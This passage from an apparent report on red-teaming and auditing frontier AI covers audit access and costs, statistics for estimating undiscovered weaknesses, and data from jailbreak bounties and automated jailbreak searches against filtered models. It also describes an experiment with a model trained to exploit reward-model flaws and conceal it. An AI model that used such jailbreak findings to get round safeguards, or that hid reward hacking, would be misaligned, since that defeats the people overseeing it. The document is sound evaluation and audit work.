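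They also had to check whether the evidence was complete. For the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages between the agents to their authors, and found that most of the messages about the attack came from agents whose transcripts they did not have. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the transcripts' coverage at roughly 30%. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a set that covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. If they had stopped after the planned two days, their report would have rested on less than a third of the evidence. Any audit that relies on material chosen by the developer needs time for a check like this, and some hours in reserve in case the check fails.

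The last step was to agree on what to publish. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It also limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private report contained more than 100, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. The final draft alone took a week from submission to publication.

Document reviews need similar negotiations. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report from summer 2025, Anthropic sent both redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, 2025). A reviewer with both can judge whether the redacted passages change the argument, but has to read the report twice.

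An audit can take much longer in elapsed time than in hours worked. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one dated 20 October and the other 5 November. Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September, before either review date. Reviews that take two or three months are useful for judging a company's reasoning, but they come too late to inform a decision about releasing the next model unless the auditors start early.

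### The METR and Redwood pilot inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research also tried a longer stay at OpenAI, each sending one researcher from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Escorts accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

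Neither organisation published the hours, but the dates allow an upper estimate. The period contains 16 weekdays, so two people working every weekday and no weekends would have worked 32 person-days, or 256 hours at eight hours a day. If they had worked every calendar day, the total would be 44 person-days. METR describes the stay as three weeks, which would make it 30 person-days without weekends.

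These figures exclude the time spent arranging the visit, any writing after 11 August, and OpenAI's own effort. If one employee escorted the pair full time, that adds up to 16 person-days, and an escort for each researcher would double that. The escorts may have done other work at the same time, but a developer should at least ask who will escort the researchers and for how long.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, although they said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The report describes the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and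 OpenAI was expanding the system during the visit.

Outsiders therefore know that two skilled people found problems in about three weeks, but they have only OpenAI's word that those problems are gone. Checking would have required a second visit, or at least a few days of renewed access. Something similar happened before the release of GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with a weakness in the safeguards and that external red-teaming had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could not properly run tests to verify the final configuration. Audit contracts should include time for retesting from the outset, because by the end of an audit the people involved have other commitments.

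METR had done a smaller exercise at Anthropic in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks (about 15 person-days, again an estimate) testing some of the company's monitoring and security systems. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and METR (2026) notes that only some METR staff saw even a redacted version. Such limits protect the developer but make it harder for an auditor's colleagues to catch mistakes.

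### An experiment with a known answer

In a real audit, there is no known answer to check the findings against, so it is hard to tell whether more time or access would have changed the result. Researchers can solve this by planting a problem in a model and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use in training, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who did not know its objective to investigate the model.

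Three of the teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed.

This is decent evidence that access can matter more than extra hours, since a team that can search the training data may find in an afternoon what it would never find by asking questions. But the experiment had only four teams and one planted objective, so some of the difference could be due to skill or luck. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas in a real audit there may be nothing, and the auditors have to decide when to stop looking. Later researchers have given the same kind of task to software, so the experiment can be repeated far more often.

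### What rules and promises require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risks. A signatory may skip this testing if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. A shortage of experts can therefore excuse a developer from outside testing.

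The US state of Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and build the most advanced models to commission annual independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Because these audits examine the developer, they will need people who can read policies, interview staff and compare records with promises. Such people are already scarce, and several large companies will need them in the same year.

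Voluntary commitments have moved faster. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members company computers, office space and access to internal tools. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. The top tier, which only METR has reached, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report.

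*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, sets out the terms of agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with about eight more weeks planned for early 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models.

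These engagements are a good deal larger than the summer pilots:

| Engagement | People | Time | Person-days (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 | Three weeks | 15 |
| Hugging Face investigation | 3 | Six days on site | 18 on site, up to 69 in all |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | 2 | 16 weekdays | Up to 32 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | Four months | About 500 |
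| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 | One year (assumed) | About 1,100 |

The estimates in the last two rows assume full-time work, with 21 working days a month for Apollo and 1,500 project hours a year for each METR employee. Either estimate would be too high if the evaluators had other duties.

Thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreements fall short of its promise. They are short pilots, the evaluators cannot use the company's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. This last objection seems the most serious. Apollo may learn a lot in 500 person-days about whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers, but that work will not replace the kind of audit Illinois will require.

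### What an audit costs

A budget that covers only expert time can miss most of an audit's cost. At the $130 an hour calculated earlier for a salaried security engineer, the 144 on-site hours of the Hugging Face investigation would cost about $19,000, and even the upper estimate of 69 person-days would cost about $72,000. The investigators estimate they used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits, more than five times the higher figure.

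The same rate gives about $33,000 for the pilot at OpenAI, $520,000 for Apollo's four months and $1.2 million for a year of METR's team at Anthropic. These estimates are rough and cover only the evaluators' labour. People who can do this work could probably earn more than $130 an hour at an AI company, so the true cost of their time may be two or three times as high.

Developers do not always pay for audits. *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though it takes free access and computing credits. Donors cover the rest, and in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months for all of its work. This protects METR's independence, but it also means that an audit costs the developer much less than it costs to carry out. Donations seem unlikely to cover every audit once the law requires them for all large developers.

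The largest published sum comes from companies with an interest in it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand evaluation capacity, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models. If the whole $200 million a year went on staff, it would pay for about 1,000 people at $195,000 each, the full yearly cost of the same security engineer. Much of it will presumably go on computing and software, so the sum is of little use for estimating the price of one audit.

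### Deep access, secrecy and delay

One argument for long access is that learning the system takes the same amount of time however long the audit lasts. An auditor who needs a week to understand a company's code has two weeks left in a three-week visit and 51 in a year. Longer stays also let auditors come back when something doesn't make sense, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation. AVERI, an auditing institute led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

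Even six people may be too few. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens the company's case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that the team "will spend most of its capacity just keeping up" with internal documents. This is one person's opinion, but the unread analysis in the Hugging Face investigation makes it plausible. The obvious remedy is for the team to check a few claims thoroughly and say publicly which ones it left out.

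Developers have real reasons to hesitate to share information with evaluators. They worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival, and the details that matter most for judging risk, such as how a company trained a model, are often the ones it most wants to protect. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says some of its safety information could help malicious actors. Evaluators can also be attacked. In August 2026 METR disclosed that intruders had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

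Controlling what information auditors can take away protects a developer's secrets better than keeping audits short. Someone who wants to steal a training method could memorise it in a day, so cutting a three-month audit to two weeks gives little protection and loses most of the findings. Company devices that stay on site give more protection, as do exclusions that still let auditors investigate the main questions. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto what METR publishes, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Those terms are much better than the ones for the summer pilot at OpenAI, where the evaluators could not disclose the redactions without permission.

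Apollo's terms fall in between. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Meeting this condition could take many hours, because asking employees is the quickest way to learn how a company works, and each useful answer may then need a second source.

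Longer access does not make auditors independent, because developers still choose them and can decline to invite them back. In the Hugging Face report, METR acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from opening future incidents to outsiders, and that this influenced some of its drafting decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator who has shared an office with a company's staff for a year may feel this pressure more strongly. Rotating evaluators would help, but it would mean teaching new people the system each time.

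Delay is easier to manage, because an audit of a developer's process does not have to wait for a finished model. Auditors can do most of the reading and interviewing between releases. Once they know the company, they need only check what has changed before a launch. If a company first brings in auditors two weeks before release, the audit will cause delay, mainly because it started so late.

For the developer with 400 expert hours, an audit the size of the OpenAI pilot would use up to 256 of them if it were paid for from the same budget. That would leave 144 hours for red-teaming, or 16 for each combination of risk and evaluation stage. Even if a donor paid the auditors, the engineers who set up the developer's own tests would still have to spend time on escorts, interviews and redactions. The developer would do better to ask for a review of one claim that the release decision depends on,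 and to have documents and data ready before the auditors arrive.

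## How findings grow with hours, and when to stop

Testers usually find the easy weaknesses first. After that, most of their successful attempts exploit weaknesses they already know about, and each new finding takes longer. Someone planning 400 hours of testing needs a rough idea of how quickly this happens and whether a week without new findings means that the system is sound or that the team has run out of ideas.

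### The discovery curve

Suppose a team comes across a particular weakness at a steady rate of *r* times an hour. In a very short period *t*, the chance of missing it is 1 − *rt*. Multiplying those chances together over *h* hours gives e^(−*rh*). The detection probability, which is the chance that an exercise of a given size finds a weakness that is there, is therefore 1 − e^(−*rh*). At a rate of 0.1 an hour, the team has a 63% chance of finding the weakness in ten hours and a 99% chance in fifty. Adding up the detection probabilities of all the weaknesses gives the expected number of distinct findings:

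**Expected findings after h hours = sum over all weaknesses of (1 − e^(−rate × h))**

Imagine a chatbot with ten weaknesses that are easy to find and ten that are hard. On average, the team finds each easy one once every 10 hours and each hard one once every 500 hours.

| Hours | Easy ones found | Hard ones found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.2 | 6.5 |
| 25 | 9.2 | 0.5 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
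| 100 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 11.8 |
| 400 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 15.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 18.6 |

Going from 50 hours to 100 adds less than one finding. At the $130 an hour calculated earlier for a security engineer, the first 50 hours cost about $600 per finding and the next 50 about $7,000.

Suppose the organiser instead gives the second 50 hours to a different team, whose background lets it find each hard weakness at a rate of 0.02 an hour. That team should find about 6.3 of the ten hard weaknesses, including 5.7 new ones that cost roughly $1,100 each. Even if it never notices an easy weakness, the two teams together find about 16.6 of the twenty in 100 hours. The first team would need about 540 hours to find as many alone.

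So when one team stops finding much that is new, the next hours should usually go to people with different skills. Hiring a second contractor may not help if both recruit from the same online community of jailbreakers, because they will probably find the same things and the organiser will pay for them twice.

Actual testing is less regular than this model. Testers learn as they go, and one successful technique may reveal several weaknesses at once, so findings come in clusters. Testers also slow down when they are tired. But the curve will flatten in much the same way whenever some weaknesses are far harder to find than others. An organiser can't tell from the flat part alone how many hard-to-find weaknesses are left.

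### Estimating what nobody has found

The two standard ways to estimate what remains undiscovered both rely on repeated discoveries. If testers keep finding the same weaknesses, there are probably few common ones left to find.

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the first method. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of weaknesses that testers have found exactly once, divided by the total number of successes. It approximates the chance that the next success will come from a weakness nobody has seen. Suppose testers record 40 successes from 12 distinct weaknesses, three of which they found only once. The estimate is 3/40, so the next success has an estimated 7.5% chance of revealing a new weakness.

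This figure estimates the share of further successes that would reveal a new weakness, but it is easily misread as the share of weaknesses still to find. In the chatbot example, the first team can expect about 51 successes in 50 hours, and on average 1.2 weaknesses will have turned up exactly once. The resulting estimate of 2.4% is correct, since only about one further success in 41 would reveal a new weakness. Yet nine of the twenty weaknesses are still unfound. They add little to the estimate because testers so rarely come across them.

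The method also assumes that successes are independent, which is often untrue in red-teaming. Someone who finds a working attack will reuse it to confirm it or to collect better examples, which adds successes that had no real chance of revealing anything new. A bounty that pays only for the first report of each weakness creates the opposite problem, because testers have no reason to submit duplicates. Almost every weakness then appears once, and the estimate approaches 100%. Organisers who want to use Good-Turing should count each weakness once per tester and ask testers to report duplicates anyway.

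The second method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Here the two catches are the findings of two teams that work separately. Say team A finds 12 weaknesses and team B finds 10, with six in common. B has found half of A's 12. If those 12 are typical of all the weaknesses, B has found about half of the total, which is therefore about 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain to be found.

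With numbers this small, the estimate depends heavily on how the organiser matches duplicates. Matching five findings would give an estimate of seven undiscovered, while matching seven would give only two.

Capture-recapture requires that the system stays the same, that the teams don't share tips, and that at least one team is equally likely to find any of the weaknesses. The last condition almost never holds. Two teams like the first one in the chatbot example would each find about 10.9 weaknesses in 50 hours and have almost ten in common. The formula would give a total of just under 12. Since the teams would already have found 11.8 between them, the organiser would conclude that the job was finished, even though eight weaknesses remained. If the second team found only hard weaknesses, the teams would have less than one in common on average, and the estimate could exceed 100.

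If the teams had similar skills, a high estimate of what remains is therefore a fairly good reason to continue, but a low estimate is weak evidence that little is left, because they will miss the same things.

### One finding in 1,736 hours

Cunningham and colleagues provide some of the best public data on how rarely testers find serious weaknesses. Their bounties covered four versions of the filters that protect Anthropic's models. They called a finding high-risk if one attack got answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as one from an unprotected model.

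| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per thousand attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier: one filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade: a cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None in the bounty |
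| Final system: a cascade that also uses the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk finding took its discoverer 30 hours. No attack got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail, so Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the paper's definition requires consistent success on only a majority of the questions, so the high-risk finding would arguably count as one.

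The final system has the lowest discovery rate, but one finding is too few to show that it is stronger than the cascade. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 findings on average, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the last generation's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The bounties also differed. For the last two systems, the team replaced half the questions, raised the top reward and showed testers sample questions with the grading criteria.

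When testers find nothing, the organiser can still put an upper limit on the discovery rate. If the true rate is *r* an hour, the chance of no discovery in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is 5%. Setting e^(−*rT*) to 0.05 gives *rT* = 3.0, so the bound is three divided by the hours, which statisticians call the rule of three. In 1,736 hours, testers found no attack that answered all eight questions, so the bound for such attacks is about 0.0017 an hour, or one per 579 hours. Testers did find one high-risk finding, so the same reasoning replaces three with 4.74 and gives a bound of one per 366 hours.

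A rate of one universal jailbreak per 579 hours would not be much protection, because ten people working 58 hours each would have a 63% chance of finding one. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,736 hours of testing is too little to show that. Lowering the bound to one per 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours without a success, over six times the estimated total for the 2025 bounty. If the example developer divides its 400 hours evenly and the testers find nothing, its bound for each combination of risk and evaluation stage is much weaker, at about one per 15 hours.

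The bound also depends on the accuracy of the log-based estimate of hours. More importantly, it applies only to the average tester of the kind who took part, and most of them may have had little chance of success. If only 5% of the hours came from people with real expertise in attacking such filters, those people would have put in about 87 hours, and the bound for people like them would be one success per 29 hours.

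This problem arose in practice with the two-stage cascade. In 569,000 attempts, nobody in the bounty found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions. At the pace of the final bounty, those attempts would have taken about 5,000 hours, which gives a bound of roughly one such attack per 1,700 hours. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

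The footnote doesn't give the experts' hours, so their discovery rate is unknown. The rule of three still holds despite their success, because it only limited what bounty testers could do. But anyone who had used that limit to argue that the cascade would resist capable attackers would have been wrong. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government institutes and the non-profit FAR.AI for testing various versions, but they don't report how such experts fared against the final version. That version's good record comes from the same kind of testing that missed the cascade's universal jailbreaks.

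### Expert time as a measure of safeguards

If skilled people can break every system, an evaluator learns more from how long they take than from whether they succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Getting answers to requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, took ten minutes of expert time on the first system and more than seven hours on the second.

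A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, oversimplifies by calling this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. On the first system, the experts found and applied an attack that was already public, whereas on the second they had to invent one. The seven hours therefore include the time spent inventing an attack, which the ten minutes leave out.

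AISI also doesn't say whether the same company made both systems. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Some of the 40-fold difference could therefore be due to differences between companies. The time also depends on the type of request. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies called expert time "a pretty rough metric" and said that his team was working on better ones.

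Luck also adds uncertainty, mainly about the size of the improvement. Suppose each figure comes from a single search and success arrives at a steady rate, as in the discovery curve. If the two systems were equally strong, a gap of at least 40-fold in favour of the later one would appear only about 2% of the time, so the later system probably was harder to break. But the same figures are also consistent with a true improvement of anywhere from about 10% to more than a thousandfold.

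Later figures are less precise. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, much longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for requests outside biology. The difference may reflect better protection against cyber misuse, but the two figures come from different models and possibly different kinds of request. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours.

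AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. Real attackers have none of this, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary criminal could break GPT-5.6 in an afternoon. OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and blocked the best one it found. AISI's success may be another case of a second team finding what the first had missed, but the testers' privileged access makes it hard to tell how much was due to skill.

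Experience also makes comparisons over time difficult. OpenAI prefers to bring back the same outside organisations because they already know its safeguards. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes a new model look easier to break than it would be for a newcomer. Attackers' methods improve too. If safeguards and testers improve at the same pace, the time to a jailbreak will stay the same even though an attacker using last year's methods would now fail.

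To compare two systems fairly, an evaluator can have the same testers attack both, with half starting on each, so that what they learn from the first doesn't always help them against the same system. The evaluator should also record the time testers spend trying known attacks separately from the time they spend developing new ones. Doing this with many testers is expensive, but even four would be better than comparing one expert's result with another's from six months earlier.

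### Attempts that end without success

All these times, like the hours that testers report with bounty submissions, describe only people who succeeded. If a tester gives up after 40 hours, we still learn that success would have taken them longer than that. Statisticians call this result censored, because the tester stopped before anyone could observe the full time.

Suppose five people attack a system. Three succeed, after 10, 20 and 30 hours, and the other two stop after 40 and 50 hours without succeeding. If the success rate is steady, the correct estimate counts all 150 hours, which gives one success per 50 hours. Averaging only the three successful attempts would give 20 hours, which is too low.

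When the rate may not be steady, the organiser can use a Kaplan-Meier curve, a method from medical research that counts only the people still working at each point. At 10 hours one of the five testers succeeds, which leaves 80% without success. At 20 hours one of the remaining four succeeds, which cuts that share by a quarter to 60%, and at 30 hours one of the remaining three succeeds, which cuts it by a third to 40%. The organiser can report that a tester of this kind has about a 60% chance of success within 30 hours, and that there were no further successes up to 50 hours.

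This only works if testers who stop would have done about as well as those who continue. That is a reasonable assumption when everyone stops because the bounty closes. But if testers leave because they are making little progress, the curve will make the system look easier to break than it is for the group as a whole.

In the Anthropic bounties, testers estimated that the previous generation's four universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours each to find. The cascade's high-risk findings took an average of 33 hours, and the final system's one finding took 30. These times alone are a poor guide to how much the filters improved. For the final system, the total effort per finding was 1,736 hours, almost 60 times the reported discovery time. Cunningham and colleagues sensibly use findings per thousand attempts as their main measure, because the other measures depend more on how much testing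 each system received.

They also point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. This is only weak evidence that the system is harder to break, because the fastest of thirteen discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if both systems are equally hard to break.

### When to stop

Most exercises stop when the hours run out. A fixed limit is easy to plan, and nobody can extend or shorten the test to get a result they like. But testers may still be finding something new every day when time is up. In the chatbot example, a ten-hour exercise would miss more than a third of the easy weaknesses.

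An organiser could instead stop after a dry spell, say 20 hours without a new finding. This is probably the riskiest of the common rules, because it ends the exercise just as the team runs out of easy weaknesses. After 50 hours in the same example, there is about a 66% chance that the next 20 will produce no new finding, although nine hard weaknesses remain. A dry spell is a better reason to change the team than to stop. Stopping when new findings become too expensive has a similar flaw, and it also treats every finding as equally important, even though one that costs $7,000 may be a universal jailbreak.

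It can be reasonable to stop at the first serious finding if it settles what the developer will do. But a developer that fixes only that weakness and releases the model won't know about the others. On Anthropic's last-generation filters, stopping there would have missed twelve of the thirteen high-risk findings.

A low estimate of the remaining weaknesses is not a reliable reason to stop, because both Good-Turing and capture-recapture can miss a large group of hard weaknesses. An organiser that still uses one of these estimates should require the second team to have different skills, and accept that the estimated total may then be too high.

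The organiser can instead choose the discovery rate it wants to rule out and apply the rule of three, testing for three times the average gap between successes at that rate. To rule out one success per 100 hours, it needs 300 hours without any. Restarting the count after a success is justified if the developer has removed the underlying weakness, because the system has changed. But if the developer has only blocked the particular prompts, and testers can still break the system once per 100 hours on average, an organiser that keeps restarting will eventually get 300 clean hours by luck, after about 1,900 hours on average. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, yet AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

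Checking results repeatedly and stopping at a convenient moment causes problems in ordinary model evaluations too. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, recommend sequential testing, in which evaluators analyse results as they arrive and stop according to criteria that suit the test's purpose. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents optstop, a sequential testing tool for evaluations in which a model attempts many tasks several times each. Optstop ends a test when the range of plausible scores is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes the statistical method behind it. In a test with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, the method removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. AISI notes that the savings may be smaller if the original plan has fewer repeats.

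These savings don't carry over to expert red-teaming. AISI warns that stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, because a single success may be what the test is meant to find, and optstop recommends collecting more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. The bounty on Anthropic's final system produced one high-risk finding in 198,000 attempts, a rate of about 0.0005%. A range may also stop changing only because nobody with the right skills has tried yet.

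However, one feature of optstop would be useful to red-team organisers: evaluators can run it on a completed test to see whether stopping early would have changed the answer. An organiser that keeps dated records of its findings can do the same with past exercises. If last year's most serious weakness turned up after 40 hours without a new finding, a rule of stopping after 20 such hours would have missed it.

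## Where automation and cheaper labour save expert time

Software can write test questions, run thousands of attacks, hold long conversations with a model and draft a report on the results. Crowdworkers and contest entrants will search for weaknesses for a fraction of a specialist's pay. But someone still has to set up the tools and check the work, and this often falls to the experts whose time the organiser hoped to save.

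### What software does at each step

| Step | What software can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Turn a written aim into a list of tests | Choosing which harms matter |
| Building tests | Draft requests, reword them, remove duplicates | Judging whether a request is realistic and truly harmful |
| Probing | Try known attacks in great numbers | Inventing approaches and following up odd answers |
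| Grading | Label most outputs | Settling doubtful or highly technical cases |
| Confirming | Rerun an attack many times | Deciding whether the answer would help someone do harm |
| Reporting | Sort results and fill in a draft | Deciding what the results justify saying |
| Retesting | Rerun recorded attacks | Looking for variations that the fix doesn't stop |

Software has changed the expert's job in test-building from writing to reviewing. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, prepared 180 technical requests for dangerous information. A language model drafted 15 candidates for each of 30 topics, three other models rated them, and staff chose six per topic. Two outside specialists then reviewed every remaining request. At ten minutes a review, that would take 60 hours of specialist time. Writing 180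 requests from scratch at half an hour each would take 90 hours, excluding review.

The specialists' review mattered because they disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives requests, where legitimate and harmful uses overlap. FAR.AI also prepared 180 simpler requests whose harmful purpose was obvious and didn't ask specialists to review them, which seems a sensible way to save their time.

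### The most that automation can save

Automating a step can save at most the time the step takes. In Ofcom's example, running the exercise takes 55 of the 143 person-days. Software that halves that time cuts the total to 115.5 person-days, a saving of 19%. A tool that makes running the exercise ten times as fast cuts the total to 93.5. Automating it fully still leaves 88 person-days, because the other steps take as long as before.

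The tool also creates work. Suppose the AI specialist spends eight days setting up and maintaining it, and the specialist in eating disorders spends six days checking false alarms. If the tool halves the running time, these 14 extra days bring the total to 129.5 days and reduce the saving from 19% to 9%. At the day rates assumed earlier, the tool lowers the bill by only 3%, from $115,200 to $111,600.

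The two specialists' combined time rises from 71 days to 82.5 because technologists run most of the exercise. An organiser who is short of experts would therefore be worse off, even though the exercise as a whole is smaller. Halving the 30 days of analysis would save only 15 person-days, but ten of them would be specialists'. Reusing the tool also helps, since most of the set-up doesn't have to be repeated.

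### What an expert added to FAR.AI's search

In July 2026 FAR.AI tested how much an expert improves an automated search. It had collected 67 building blocks for attacks, most of them public, which software can combine in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer picked another 500. FAR.AI tried all 1,500 on four leading models.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Price of finding one by random search |
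|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The expert's list was half as long, so the raw counts understate the difference. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a rate 12 times as high. On Gemini, the expert's rate was 26 times as high.

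The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack had to work on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area to count as universal. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it worked on fewer than four. Where an attack passed, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests and ran the full set only if it worked on at least half of them.

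These counts are probably too low, since the automated graders missed about 24% of human-confirmed successes. If they missed successes evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. However, the 385 universal jailbreaks represent fewer than 385 distinct weaknesses, because the attacks share building blocks and many are probably variations on the same idea.

Timm and colleagues also conclude that expert guidance amplified known weaknesses and did not uncover different ones. Across the ten combinations of area and model for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean that both put the ten in exactly the same order.

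But the design gave the expert little chance to find different attacks. The red-teamer had to use the same building blocks as the software, spread the choices evenly over 23 basic types of attack, and settle the whole list in advance. FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, although adapting is much of what a skilled red-teamer does in an ordinary session. So the experiment measured what an expert knows about which attacks tend to work, but not what the same expert could do in a week without these restrictions.

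Even so, the method is a good example of how to save expert time. If choosing each combination took five minutes, choosing 500 would take about 42 hours. FAR.AI used the method on seven models, including older versions, so this would average about six hours per model.

The prices don't include any of this labour. FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on the model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* rightly describes them as API credits, or fees for using the models. The figure of over $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, calculated with the rule of three because there were no successes to divide by.

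Human checking can cost about as much as the computing. Random search on the two weaker models produced 63 jailbreaks at $58 each and 18 at $278 each, which implies about $8,700 in fees. To test the graders, five FAR.AI staff made 720 judgements of individual answers. If each judgement took five minutes and staff time cost $130 an hour, the checking would take 60 hours and cost $7,800. An organiser repeating the exercise on its own model would also need the toolkit, and Timm and colleagues say their prices assume an attacker who already has it.

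The estimated price of an attack also depends on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, puts the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber area at $24. The full report also gives an estimate of $206, which accounts for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. Both methods rank the models in the same order, so the prices are more useful for comparing models than for planning a budget.

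Experts may still find problems when a test finds none. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI's experts, who had much better access, found them in every round of testing GPT-5.6. A developer that had run only the 1,500 fixed attacks could have concluded that its safeguards needed no more work.

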